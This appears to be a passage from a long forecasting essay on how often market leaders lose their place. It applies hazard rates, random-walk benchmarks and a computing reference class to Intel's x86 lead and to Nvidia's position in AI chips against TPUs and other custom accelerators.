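Losing share has also hurt Intel less in 2026 than it would have in a flat market. Server processor shipments grew nearly 20% in the year to the second quarter. Based on Mercury's share figures, Intel's shipments grew by about 8% and AMD's by about 50%. Intel's data centre revenue grew by 59%, its fastest growth ever, in the same quarter that its overall share fell to a 31-year low. Shortages let Intel sell nearly everything it could make, so its share currently reflects how much it can make as much as what customers prefer.

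The evidence is mixed on how much share of the processor market matters. Bob Swan, then Intel's chief executive, said in December 2019 that he wanted his staff to stop thinking about having 90% of that market and aim for about 30% of a much larger one that included AI and networking chips. Most of the growth he had in mind went to Nvidia. But AI services have also raised demand for ordinary server processors, and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, called AI agents the next "killer app" for them (Kovar 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). AMD took $8.5 billion from data centres in the third quarter of 2026, 64% of its revenue, and expects its AI chips alone to bring in more than $30 billion in 2027. Intel has no AI chip business of comparable size, so it depends much more heavily on the processor market, where AMD is catching up.

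## How often market leaders lose their place

A fair base rate has to come from a list of leaders made in advance, not from cases like mainframes, x86 processors, disk drives and phones, which are famous for how they turned out. Two New York University professors, George Hotchkiss and Richard Franken, published such a list in a 1923 book. They had asked 1,024 American college students to name the first brand that came to mind in each of 100 product categories, including soup, typewriters and motorcycles.

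### The leaders of 1923

In 1983 the magazine *Advertising Age* took 25 brands that had led their categories in 1923 and reported that 19 of them (76%) were still first. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) reprints the list, which includes Coca-Cola, Gillette and Kodak cameras. Marketing scholars kept citing the result as evidence that leaders last for generations. Peter Golder later went back to the 1923 book that listed the leaders and looked up the 1997 leader in every category that was still relevant. Writing for the business school NYU Stern, Golder reported that only 23% of the 1923 leaders were still first and that 28% had failed altogether. Golder concluded that the magazine had picked its 25 categories to show leaders lasting.

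The difference is easier to judge as a hazard rate, the chance that a leader loses its place in a given year. If 23% of leaders survive 74 years, the average hazard rate is about 2% (the 74th root of 0.23 is 0.98), and half of all leaders fall within 35 years. The magazine's 25 brands imply a rate of about 0.5%, at which half would fall within about 150 years.

Among food and drink brands, 39% kept first place, compared with 16% of durable goods brands and no clothing brands. The size of the original lead mattered too. Of the brands that had dominated a well-known category in 1923, 42% were still first, compared with 15% of leaders in categories where no brand had a pronounced lead. Golder's 23% is probably a little too low, because the survey measured which brands students thought of, and some of those may never have had the largest sales.

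Golder and Tellis had found the same distortion in research on pioneers, the firms that sell first in a new market. Earlier studies used databases that contained only surviving businesses, and put the average pioneer's market share at 29%. Golder and Tellis traced about 500 brands in 50 categories through old publications and found that almost half of the pioneers had failed. The firms that led their markets early on did much better, and had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. The gap was shorter in mainframes, where Remington Rand sold a machine to the US Census Bureau in 1951 and IBM entered in 1953 and dominated by 1955.

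### Seven dates between 1921 and 2010

Golder, Irwin and Mitra (2013), in *Long-Term Market Leadership Persistence*, extended this work to 125 consumer categories. They identified the leaders in 1921, 1962, 1982, 1995, 2000, 2005 and 2010. According to *The Battle to Retain Market Leadership* in strategy+business, the leader at one date still led at the next in 66% of cases, a new leader had taken over in about 30%, and a former leader had returned in 4%.

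The 66% survival figure is of little use to a forecaster by itself, because the dates it compares are between five and 41 years apart. If 66% of leaders survived five years, about 8% would fall each year, compared with 2% if the period were 20 years and 1% if it were 41. Golder and colleagues therefore estimated how long it took for half of the leaders to fall. Their estimates range from 12 to 52 years, depending on the era and the type of product, and are much shorter for recent eras.

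A half-life of 12 years means a hazard rate of about 5.6% a year, since 0.944^12 is about 0.5. A half-life of 52 years means about 1.3% a year. The table applies these rates, and those from the 1923 list, to a lead of 45 years, which is how long Intel has led in processors for IBM-compatible PCs.

| Group of leaders | Record | Hazard rate | Chance of lasting 10 years | Chance of lasting 45 years |
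|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Advertising Age*'s 25 brands | 76% first after 60 years | 0.5% | 96% | 81% |
| Slowest group, 1921–2010 | half gone in 52 years | 1.3% | 88% | 55% |
| All leaders of 1923 | 23% first after 74 years | 2.0% | 82% | 41% |
| Durable goods, 1923 | 16% first after 74 years | 2.4% | 78% | 33% |
| Fastest group, 1921–2010 | half gone in 12 years | 5.6% | 56% | 7% |

Small differences in the hazard rate, the yearly chance that a leader loses its place, hardly affect a forecast for next year, but they compound over longer periods. Intel's run as market leader would be unremarkable at a rate of 1.3% but rare at 5.6%.

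Nearly 50 of the 125 categories were technology products that had emerged in recent decades, but Golder and colleagues do not summarise the results for technology separately. Food and household supplies were above average for persistence, personal care was about average, and clothing and durables were below it. In Tuck School of Business' *A Few Words On…Brand Leadership*, Golder said that a leader in a mature market should expect to last only 11 to 16 years and that for technology products "it's even less than that", without giving a number. An average of 11 to 16 years implies a hazard rate of 6% to 9% a year. That is hard to reconcile with an earlier version of the same research, in which fewer than 5% of leaders lost their place from one year to the next, according to Tuck School of Business' *Don’t Cry for Coca-Cola*. Golder may have had only recent decades in mind. It seems safest to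 place technology leaders near the bottom of the table, with a hazard rate of 5% or more a year.

Golder and colleagues also excluded products whose popularity had collapsed, such as typewriters and fountain pens, so their figures don't cover leaders that lost importance along with their products. Underwood, the leading typewriter brand of 1923, had about the same revenue as IBM in 1937. By 1957 IBM's revenue was about 15 times as large, and Underwood had spent $12 million on an attempt to enter computers that it abandoned after 18 months. Falling so far behind IBM mattered much more than losing first place in typewriters. The study's hazard rates therefore measure only part of the danger to hardware firms.

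### Do fallen leaders come back?

Golder and colleagues concluded that leaders who lose first place very rarely regain it. Tuck School of Business' *For Fallen Brand Leaders, an Uphill Climb* reports that 330 of 500 leaders kept first place and that an old leader returned in 18 cases. Those 18 cases are 4% of the 500 leaders, but 11% of the 170 cases in which the lead changed hands. The study also used only seven dates, so it would miss a leader that fell in 1965 and recovered by 1975.

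A second dataset covers shorter spells, following 883 product categories through 23 quarters between 2003 and 2008. In it, 1,004 leaders regained first place within three quarters of losing it, another 219 did so over the next 13 quarters, and only four did so in the 17th and 18th. Part of that decline comes from the length of the record, because a leader that fell in the tenth quarter could be followed for only 13 more. Still, most recoveries came quickly, so a forecast that defines losing the lead by one quarter's ranking will count many losses that soon reverse. Four consecutive quarters out of first place would be a better threshold.

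Leaders were also more likely to keep their place when growth was slow and when inflation or unemployment was high. Golder suggests that in bad times shops cut their mid-priced brands and buyers stick to names they trust. This explanation probably does not carry over to companies choosing processors, but the pattern is a reason not to apply a hazard rate from a recession to a boom.

### What chance alone would produce

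Economists have long disagreed about whether 20 years is a long time to lead a market. Followers of the historian Alfred Chandler think leaders last because they are more capable than their rivals, while followers of the economist Joseph Schumpeter expect innovators to push leaders out. John Sutton pointed out that neither side had said what benchmark it was using. *Market Share Dynamics and the 'Persistence of Leadership' Debate* (Sutton, 2004) proposed one in which the gap between the leader and the second firm follows a random walk, so that each year it is as likely to widen as to narrow, whatever happened the year before.

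Chance alone produces surprisingly long leads. Suppose two equally good firms are level in 2010 and the gap between them then moves at random until 2026. The chance that neither overtakes the other after 2018 is one half, whatever the size of the yearly movements. In that case, an observer in 2026 would see a firm that had led for at least eight years and would probably look for something about the firm that explained its success.

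To use the benchmark, a forecaster has to know how much market shares usually move. Sutton found that the variance of a firm's yearly change in share, which is the square of its typical size, grows in proportion to the share itself. A firm with 40% of a market therefore swings by about twice as many points as a firm with 10%. One explanation is that a large firm sells more products, so it receives more shocks of about the same size. Taking the square root of each share removes this effect, because the yearly changes in the square roots are about equally large for big and small firms. If σ is the typical size of those changes in an industry, and m₁ and m₂ are the shares of the two leading firms, the gap between them is

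(√m₁ − √m₂) / (√2 × σ)

The √2 is there because when two firms each move independently by a typical amount σ, the gap between them typically moves by √2 × σ. The result is the gap between the two firms, measured in typical years of movement.

The chance that the second firm overtakes the leader within T years is then approximately 2Φ(−gap/√T), where Φ is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below a given value. Dividing by √T accounts for the spread of a random walk, which typically moves four times as far in 16 years as in one. The factor of 2 accounts for firms that overtake the leader and then fall back. Once the firms are level, the gap is equally likely to go either way, so for every path that ends with the challenger in front, there is an equally likely path that reached zero but ended with the old leader in front.

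If the shares are 40% and 20% and σ is 0.3, the leader's share typically moves by about four points a year. The square roots of the shares are 6.32 and 4.47, a difference of 1.85. Dividing by 0.424 gives a gap of 4.37, and dividing that by √15 gives 1.13. A draw from the bell curve falls below −1.13 about 13% of the time. Doubling that gives a chance of about 26% that the leader loses its lead within 15 years.

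| Years ahead | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the second firm has overtaken | 5% | 17% | 26% | 33% | 49% |

The hazard rate starts low because the challenger needs time to close the gap. It peaks at a little under 3% after about seven years, then declines because many of the remaining leaders have moved further ahead.

### Forty-five Japanese industries

Sutton tested the benchmark on 45 narrow Japanese industries, from margarine to photocopiers, over 23 years from the mid-1970s. Japan suited the test because mergers among leading firms were rare there. For each industry, Sutton used the actual yearly changes to simulate many random walks, which is more accurate than using the formula, and added up the chances that the leader would be overtaken.

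In the 15 years from the sixth year of the data, the second firm overtook the first in 11 industries, against 14.7 expected from chance. This alone is weak evidence that leaders last longer than chance implies, because 95% of the simulations gave between 9.4 and 18.9. The timing is more suggestive, with ten overtakings in the first eight years, close to the 10.8 expected, and only one in the next seven, when chance would have produced about four. Sutton also looked at 18 industries in which the two firms had drawn level at some point. In the second half of the years that remained after that, chance implies another crossing in nine of these industries, but there was one in only five.

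Eleven of 45 in 15 years is a hazard rate of about 1.9% a year, close to the rate for American brands since 1923. Kato and Honjo (2009), in *The persistence of market leadership*, reported that Japanese leaders kept their position for an average of 20 years from 1975. Their data end in 2004, so if they counted leaders still in place then as having lasted 29 years, a hazard rate of about 2.7% would produce that average, rather than the 5% it would otherwise imply. They also found that leaders lasted longer in industries that need a lot of capital and less long in those that spend heavily on research. Chip making needs both, so the finding doesn't show whether its leaders should last longer or less long than others.

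In the article's final version, Sutton (2007) concluded that leaders in some industries lasted about as long as chance would predict while leaders in others clearly lasted longer, and that none of the usual industry characteristics separated the two groups. Three office machine industries in the sample all had fast technical change but followed different patterns. Cash registers went from electromechanical to electronic to networked, and market shares swung wildly as one firm after another got ahead. In photocopiers, the third-largest firm of 1974 caught up with the leader, and the two then shared first place for 15 years. In pocket calculators, the top two firms both kept gaining share from everyone else. Sutton saw nothing measurable in 1974 that a forecaster could have used to predict which pattern each industry would follow.

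### Why the formula fails for Intel and AMD

Sutton's method assumes that the two leading firms' gains and losses in market share are independent. This held in most of the 45 industries, where the correlation was close to zero because customers who left one leader often went to a smaller firm. In the four industries where the top two held more than 90% of sales, the correlation was −0.889, so when one gained a point of market share, the other usually lost one.

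Intel and AMD together sell almost every x86 processor, so the same applies to them. If one firm has 70% of the market and the other 30%, and σ is again 0.3, the formula gives the smaller firm about an 8% chance of taking the lead within 15 years. If each firm's gain is exactly the other's loss, the difference between their shares moves by 2σ a year instead of √2 × σ, and the chance rises to about 21%.

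The method still fails with that correction. With only two firms, both shares must change by the same number of points, so their variances are equal. But under Sutton's rule, the variance of the firm with 70% should be more than twice that of the firm with 30%. These requirements conflict, and a forecaster who picks one σ for both firms will be wrong about at least one of them. The four Japanese industries don't provide a base rate either, because none of their leaders fell. They all had large gaps and stable shares, so almost no change would be expected by chance.

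The random-walk formula also fits servers poorly, because a random walk falls as often as it rises, and AMD's share of x86 server processors has risen in almost every year since 2018. A formula that assumes no trend can't answer the useful questions, which are what has caused the rise and how long it will last.

### Whether a long lead predicts a longer one

If every leader faced the same constant hazard rate, knowing how long a firm had led would not help predict how much longer it would last. A firm that had led for 45 years would be as likely to last another ten as one that took over last month. That chance would be 56% at the fast rate in the table and 88% at the slow one.

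However, some leaders are more durable than others, and a long lead is evidence of durability. Suppose half of all leaders have a 5.6% chance of losing their place each year, half have a 1.3% chance, and nobody can tell them apart at the start. After 45 years, 7% of the fragile leaders and 55% of the durable ones are still in place, so a survivor has an 88% chance of being durable. Its chance of lasting another ten years is 84%, compared with 72% for a new leader. A long lead should therefore raise the estimate, though by only 12 percentage points in this example.

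The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a cruder rule in 1993. If an observer comes upon something at a random moment in its life, the chance that it will last at least another t years is its age divided by its age plus t. A 45-year lead would therefore have a 45/55, or 82%, chance of lasting at least another ten years. But the rule assumes a random moment, and people are asking in 2026 how long Intel will last because its share has just fallen to a 31-year low. A moment chosen for that reason is more likely than a random one to come near the end of a lead.

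Choosing Intel because it lasted causes a different error. If 20 hardware markets each had a leader in 1981, all with the 5.6% hazard rate, each leader would have only a 7% chance of still leading in 2026, but the chance that at least one would is nearly 80%. Writers would then study the survivor and describe its special strengths. Its survival is real evidence about that one firm, as in the example of the two kinds of leader, but very little evidence about how long hardware leaders usually last. Estimating a base rate from Intel and IBM therefore repeats *Advertising Age*'s mistake.

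How long a firm has led also matters less once the market shares are known, and is most useful when a forecaster knows little else. On Sutton's benchmark, a leader's prospects depend only on the size of its current lead and how much market shares move each year. A firm that has led for 45 years is therefore no safer than one that has led for two if both are two points ahead.

### Computing leaders as a reference class

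The table lists ten leaders in computing, which is closer to processors than consumer brands or Japanese margarine. Most of the years are approximate, because the early figures are poor and deciding when a market stops mattering takes judgement. Seagate is the only leader listed that had no platform to protect it.

| Leader and market | First from | Until | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
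| IBM, mainframes | 1955 | still first | 71 | loss of importance, about 1990 |
| DEC, minicomputers | about 1965 | about 1990 | 25 | loss of importance |
| Zilog's Z80, small business computers | about 1978 | about 1983 | 5 | loss of rank |
| Seagate, 5.25-inch disk drives | about 1981 | about 1990 | 9 | loss of importance |
| Intel, processors for IBM-compatible PCs | 1981 | still first | 45 | loss of share |
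| IBM, PCs | about 1982 | 1994 | 12 | loss of rank |
| Sun, workstations | about 1988 | about 2000 | 12 | loss of importance |
| Symbian, smartphones | about 2002 | 2010 | 8 | loss of rank |
| Android, smartphones | 2010 | still first | 16 | none so far |
| Nvidia, AI chips | about 2012 | still first | 14 | none so far |

The hazard rate for a group of market leaders is the number of leads that ended divided by the total years the group's members spent in the lead. The rate depends heavily on which leaders and which endings a forecaster counts.

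| Reference class | Leads that ended | Years in the lead | Hazard rate | Chance of ten more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM in mainframes and Intel, loss of rank | 0 | 116 | 0% | 100% |
| All ten, loss of rank | 3 | 217 | 1.4% | 87% |
| All ten, loss of rank or importance | 7 | 181 | 3.9% | 67% |
| Only the six leads that are over | 6 | 71 | 8.5% | 41% |

The top and bottom rows are useless as forecasts because the choice of leaders determines the result in advance. The two middle rows use the same ten leaders and differ only in what counts as the end of a lead. A reasonable starting estimate is about 87% that Intel will still sell the most x86 processors in 2036, and closer to 67% that this lead will still be worth having.

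Neither figure is precise. Three losses of rank in 217 years are compatible with a true hazard rate of about 0.3% to 4% a year, which puts the chance of ten more years between 66% and 97%. The list also includes only leaders that people remember. Adding forgotten ones, which probably led only briefly, would raise the rate. That is one reason to give some weight to the larger samples from soap and cash registers, where researchers could count every firm.

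### How accurate technology forecasts have been

Instead of using a base rate, forecasters can rely on the judgement of people who know the technology, and several studies have checked how good that judgement is. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel score the list in 2002 and found that fewer than half had arrived by then. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, helped by steady trends in cost and performance that were easy to extend.

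In *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine features of past forecasts and found that only time horizon and method had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones, and quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones. The events experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually, but quantitative methods predicted the timing more accurately.

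That split matches much of the record in computer hardware, where informed people often identified the right challenger but got the date wrong by years. However, Fye and colleagues found that forecasters expected events too late about as often as too early, whereas published forecasts about hardware leaders tend to predict falls too soon, probably because people seldom publish forecasts of no change.

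Statistical models can also predict disruption. Sood and Tellis, who found that attacks from below rarely bring down a leader, tested their model on cases they had not used to build it, and it predicted a good share of the disruptions with few false alarms. Predicting what a technology will be able to do is still easier than predicting who will lead a market, because performance often follows a trend for decades, while whether a leader keeps its place depends on what its rivals do.

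The base rate sets a minimum standard for forecasters. Suppose the true hazard rate is 2% a year, so that 82% of leaders last ten years. A forecaster who knows nothing about the firms and gives each an 82% chance of lasting that long will average a Brier score of 0.15. One who is always certain that the leader will last will average 0.18, and one who is always certain that it will fall will average 0.82.

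## Forecasts that Nvidia will lose its lead in AI chips

Nvidia, an American chip designer founded in 1993, sells most of the chips that train and run AI models. People have predicted the end of its lead for about as long as it has had one. These predictions are harder to score than those about Intel because estimates of Nvidia's lead vary widely. Estimates of its market share published in 2026 range from about 60% to 95%, though all of them rank it first.

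### From graphics to neural networks

Nvidia's first customers mostly wanted to play video games. Drawing a scene means doing the same small calculation for millions of pixels, and a chip can do thousands of these at once because most don't depend on one another. A graphics processor, or GPU, therefore has many simple arithmetic units, whereas an ordinary processor has a few fast, complicated cores.

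In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that let programmers use its GPUs for calculations unrelated to graphics. CUDA ran on ordinary gaming cards, so a student could learn it on a home PC. For several years its main users were scientists, and it brought in little money.

Neural networks need the same kind of arithmetic. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million adjustable numbers, called weights, and running it takes a million multiplications, which can all be done at the same time. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained a network on two Nvidia gaming cards and won an image recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Other researchers adopted the same method and hardware. Nvidia's rise was itself a case of indirect entry, since a platform for gamers and scientists took over work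 that data centres had done on Intel's processors.

Demand for AI chips rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, Nvidia's data centre revenue was $15.0 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023 and $115.3 billion two years later. Data centre revenue in the following nine months was $131.4 billion.

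### What holds customers

Koh (2026) explains in *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* that companies building their products on CUDA tie their code to Nvidia and find it a hassle to switch, even to cheaper or faster chips. CUDA also includes many ready-made routines, so programmers don't have to write complex functions themselves. A similar software advantage protected x86, but AMD sells chips that run x86 programs unchanged, and no rival does this for CUDA programs. Customers who switch to AMD's AI chips have to convert their code first.

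Nvidia also sells the equipment that connects its chips. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. If they spend 30% of their time waiting for data, 10,000 chips do the work of 7,000, so a rival with a better chip but slower connections can still have the slower system. Nvidia bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020 and now sells whole racks of linked chips. AMD began shipping its first comparable system, Helios, in the second half of 2026.

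Nvidia's third hold on the market is manufacturing capacity. Nvidia owns no factories and relies on TSMC, which also makes most of its rivals' chips. An AI chip has to sit right beside its memory, and CoWoS, TSMC's process for joining the two, has been in short supply. According to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), Nvidia secured about 60% of that capacity for 2026. Broadcom, which helps Google and others design chips, had about 15%, and AMD about 11%. Customers who prefer another chip may therefore be unable to get it in 2026. These bookings are more useful to a forecaster than opinions about the products, because they limit how much market share can shift within about a year.

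### Why the largest buyers can leave

Intel's customers included thousands of software publishers and millions of offices, whereas Nvidia's top four or five customers provide about half of its data centre revenue, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also reports that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

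A buyer of that size can afford to rewrite its software. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on Nvidia's chips, another chip would do the same work for 20% less, and switching would take 500 engineers one year at $1 million each. Switching would cost $500 million and save $2 billion a year, so three months of savings would cover the cost. A company that spends $1 million a year on chips would save $200,000 a year, which wouldn't pay for one engineer. The software is therefore a much stronger barrier to switching for the second company than for the first.

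AI programs are also easier to move to another chip than the office software that tied people to x86. Most developers write them in PyTorch, a free toolkit that Meta started, which passes the arithmetic to whatever chip the computer uses. In *How Nvidia's CUDA Monopoly In Machine Learning Is Breaking* (2023), Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis argued that PyTorch's second version would weaken Nvidia's hold, because it could cut the number of operations a rival chip maker has to support from about 2,000 to about 250.

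Several large buyers now use custom accelerators, AI chips they have designed for their own needs. Google has used its TPU chips in its own data centres since 2015 and has recently begun selling them to other companies. This is another case of indirect entry, this time against Nvidia. *没有黄仁勋的英伟达，还能守住芯片霸主地位吗* (郑, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that Google had nearly 100 TPU customers by November 2026. *Google’s TPU Moment, with OpenAI, Oracle & Anthropic* (Parekh, 2026) reported that OpenAI planned to buy TPUs and that roughly $400 billion of the AI company Anthropic's computing commitments were tied to them.

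Designing a good chip is still difficult, even for rich companies. Tom's Hardware reports that Microsoft's first attempt, Maia 100, never ran production AI services at scale, and that its successor was about six months late. Tesla disbanded the team behind its Dojo chip and went back to relying on Nvidia for training. Meta, which has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, ordered millions more from Nvidia in 2026.

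Nvidia's executives have two answers to the threat. Ian Buck, who runs its data centre business, argues that a chip built for a single model hard-wires that model, while a programmable GPU keeps getting faster as people improve the software. This is true of single-model chips but hardly applies to TPUs, which have run many generations of models. Colette Kress, the finance chief, has pointed out that governments, smaller cloud companies and ordinary businesses have no interest in designing chips. Her answer is stronger because those customers make up about half of Nvidia's market.

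Nvidia could lose many of its largest customers' orders and still be the largest supplier. In the last quarter of 2025 it supplied 65.5% of the AI computing power that the main chip designers shipped, and Google supplied about 22%, according to figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. If the biggest customers accounted for half of Nvidia's share and replaced half of that with Google's chips, Nvidia would fall to 49% and Google would rise to 38%.

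SemiAnalysis argues that TPUs are so cheap to run that customers benefit even before turning one on, presumably because they can get a discount from Nvidia by threatening to switch. Nvidia's profit margin is about 75%, some 20 points above its nearest competitor's, according to 虎嗅网's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026). Nvidia could cut prices a long way to keep its customers, so competition might reduce its profits before its market share.

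### Why the estimates run from 60% to 95%

The research firm Futurum says that Nvidia controls 95% of the market for data centre GPUs and AMD about 4.5%, as 郑 reports. These shares exclude TPUs and other custom accelerators. Earlier estimates were similar. TechInsights counted 3.76 million Nvidia chips among the 3.85 million data centre GPUs shipped in 2023, or 98%, according to TheCCPress' *Nvidia holds 92% AI data center share amid $700B buildout*. IDC put Nvidia's share of the market for servers with GPUs at over 90% in late 2024, according to Khan's *Worldwide Server Market Saw A Staggering 91% Year-on-Year Growth*.

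Estimates of Nvidia's share of all AI chips are lower and vaguer. Koh gives "around 80%" and attributes it only to industry estimates. A figure of 81% also circulates, but its author and method are unclear. Tom's Hardware gives about 70%, 虎嗅网 about 90%, and Marketplace's *Leadership shakeup could cost Nvidia its dominance* (2026) 70% to 90%.

Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives the lowest and best-documented figure, putting Nvidia's share of total AI computing power at over 60%. This is probably the source of the "three-fifths" in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). Epoch's figure covers chips already shipped, not current sales. Epoch generated the estimates in January 2026, so the figure predates the November articles that repeat it.

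Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts the chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered and converts them into equivalents of the H100, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A chip that can do 2.3 times as many basic operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100s. The conversion uses specifications on paper, so it doesn't account for differences in memory, connections and software.

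Epoch's quarterly table also estimates the number of chips and what buyers paid. The table below adds up Epoch's figures for January to September 2024, a period for which they cover all five designers.

| Share of AI chips, January–September 2024 | By number of chips | By computing power | By money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 44% | 61% | 78% |
| Google | 26% | 13% | 8% |
| Amazon | 19% | 12% | 2% |
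| AMD | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Huawei | 6% | 4% | 7% |
| Nvidia, counting only GPUs (its own and AMD's) | 89% | 86% | 94% |

One dataset gives roughly 95%, 80% or 60%, depending on what one counts. The Amazon figures are the weakest, as Epoch says, and leave out the cost of Amazon's older chips.

Nvidia's share of the money is larger than its share of computing power because it charges more for the same computing power. Its customers paid about $27,500 for each H100's worth, while Google paid about $12,600 because it buys chips of its own design from Broadcom and avoids Nvidia's margin. The 78% is therefore the right figure for who earns the money, but it overstates how much of the world's AI work Nvidia's chips do.

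Nvidia's share of the computing power in Epoch's table fell from 85% in 2023 to 61% in the first nine months of 2024, mostly because the table doesn't include Amazon, AMD or Huawei before 2024. Among the same five designers, Nvidia's share was higher in late 2025, at 65.5%, than in 2024. Marketplace reports that Nvidia's share has been slipping in the last year or so, but Epoch's data up to the end of 2025 doesn't show this.

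Nvidia's decline is clear in China, where American export controls have kept out its best chips. IDC estimated its share of the Chinese market at 55% in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026). In the first half of 2026 Nvidia had 34% and Huawei 28%, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34%* (2026). Nvidia's shipments there fell 44% in a year, while Huawei's rose from a little over 300,000 chips to 572,000. If this continues, Nvidia will lose first place in China within a year, mostly because of government action.

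### Forecasts made before 2025

Early forecasters expected specialised chips to displace GPUs. Around the end of 2018, the consultancy McKinsey forecast that by 2025 custom chips would do about half of the AI training in data centres and GPUs about 40%. The table also lists other forecasts from the period.

| Forecast | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, December 2017: custom and reprogrammable chips will be over 25% of machine learning chips in data centres by the end of 2018 | nobody published a reliable count for 2018 | can't be scored |
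| McKinsey, about 2018: custom chips will do half of training by 2025 | GPUs had about 70% of the computing power shipped in late 2025, for all uses | right direction, much too early |
| Patel, January 2023: CUDA's monopoly is breaking | Nvidia's data centre revenue rose more than sevenfold in two years | plausible mechanism, no date |
| Vijay Rakesh of the bank Mizuho, July 2023: Nvidia will have about 75% of the market in 2027 | 78% of spending in 2024, by Epoch's estimates | open, plausible |
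| Pat Gelsinger of Intel, December 2023: CUDA is a shallow barrier that the whole industry wants to remove | Intel's own AI chip missed its targets | no date, poor so far |
| Gil Luria of the broker D.A. Davidson, January 2024: a severe downturn for Nvidia by 2026 | it was still growing faster than many rivals in August 2026 | wrong |

McKinsey was right about custom chips in general but did not foresee how fast GPUs would improve. From 2017, Nvidia added circuits for neural network arithmetic to its GPUs, much as Intel had put RISC techniques inside its x86 chips. This made Nvidia's GPUs more specialised, so forecasters were partly wrong to treat general GPUs and specialised chips as alternatives.

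Patel's argument about the software was sound, and large buyers have since moved much of their work to other chips. However, the market grew so quickly that customers could depend on Nvidia somewhat less while its sales still grew many times over. As a forecast of Nvidia's share or sales, the article would have been badly wrong for at least three years.

Prediction platforms have asked mostly about Nvidia's share price and its rank among the world's most valuable companies. Polymarket, for example, regularly takes bets on that rank. Neither measure shows which firm sells the most AI chips.

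### Will custom accelerators outship GPUs?

Most of the open forecasts concern custom accelerators and not any single rival.

| Forecast | By | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Custom accelerators will outship Nvidia's GPUs at some point in the year | Nomura, a Japanese broker, mid-2025 | 2026 |
| 27.8% of AI servers shipped will use custom chips | TrendForce, January 2026 | 2026 |
| Broadcom's AI chip revenue will exceed $100 billion | Hock Tan, its chief executive, early 2026 | 2027 |
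| Custom chips will be 45% of the AI chip market | JPMorgan, 2025 | 2028 |
| Shipments of custom accelerators will pass those of data centre GPUs | Counterpoint Research, early 2026 | 2028 |
| Google's TPU sales will be worth $138 billion | an analyst cited by Parekh, 2026 | 2028 |

JPMorgan's and Counterpoint's forecasts conflict if they count the same chips, since 45% is less than half. TrendForce's figures suggest that custom chips will overtake GPUs later than Counterpoint forecast. TrendForce expected shipments of custom chips to grow 44.6% in 2026 and those of GPUs 16.1%, according to Tom's Hardware. If those growth rates repeated every year, starting from a split of 28% custom chips to 72% GPUs, custom chips would draw level around the end of 2030. They would have to gain on GPUs much faster to draw level in 2028.

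But TrendForce's 27.8% refers to servers rather than individual chips. Epoch estimates that Google and Amazon received about 2.7 million custom chips in the first nine months of 2024, against 2.9 million GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, although the custom chips had only a quarter of the computing power. Counterpoint's forecast could therefore come true without much change in Nvidia's position, especially if Amazon buys large numbers of small chips. A forecast of computing power or revenue would be much more informative.

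Google's growth may not mean that it is gaining share in AI chips. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reported that the computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. But the Google figure for the last quarter of 2025 was already 976,000 H100 equivalents, so shipments had been flat for about half a year before the increase. Over the whole nine months they roughly doubled, which is growth of about 2.6 times a year. Total AI computing power has been growing by about 3.3 times a year since 2022, so unless that growth has slowed, Google has at best kept its share.

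Broadcom's target looks easier. Its results and guidance suggest that AI revenue for the 2026 financial year should come to about $57 billion, and Tan has said that it might double in 2027 (Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*). He also says that Google's newest TPU matches or beats Nvidia's latest GPU, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. The revenue forecast deserves more weight than the comparison, because Tan is selling those chips and his investors will check the forecast.

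Even if all of these forecasts came true, Nvidia could still be first. TechInsights' *Datacenter AI Accelerators Q3 2025* (2026) forecasts that the AI processor market will pass $500 billion by 2028. TPU sales of $138 billion would be about 28% of that, and Nvidia would have to fall below that share to lose its rank. Some analysts also expected custom chips to do best at inference (running finished models), which is steadier work than training. But Chen's *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (2026) reported in June that Nvidia's dominance was spreading into inference too.

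Google's outside sales also make "custom" a poor category for future forecasts. A TPU that Google designs for itself and sells to nearly 100 other companies is close to an ordinary product. Before 2028, forecasters should state whether they count it as custom.

### Is Nvidia the next Intel, or the next Cisco?

Intel lost share when its factories fell behind and AMD could offer customers a better chip that ran the same software. Nvidia can't fall behind in manufacturing in the same way, because it uses TSMC, as its main rivals do. For the same reason, it can't have the kind of manufacturing lead that protected Intel for decades. AMD has a harder task against Nvidia than it had against Intel, because customers who switch must adapt their code.

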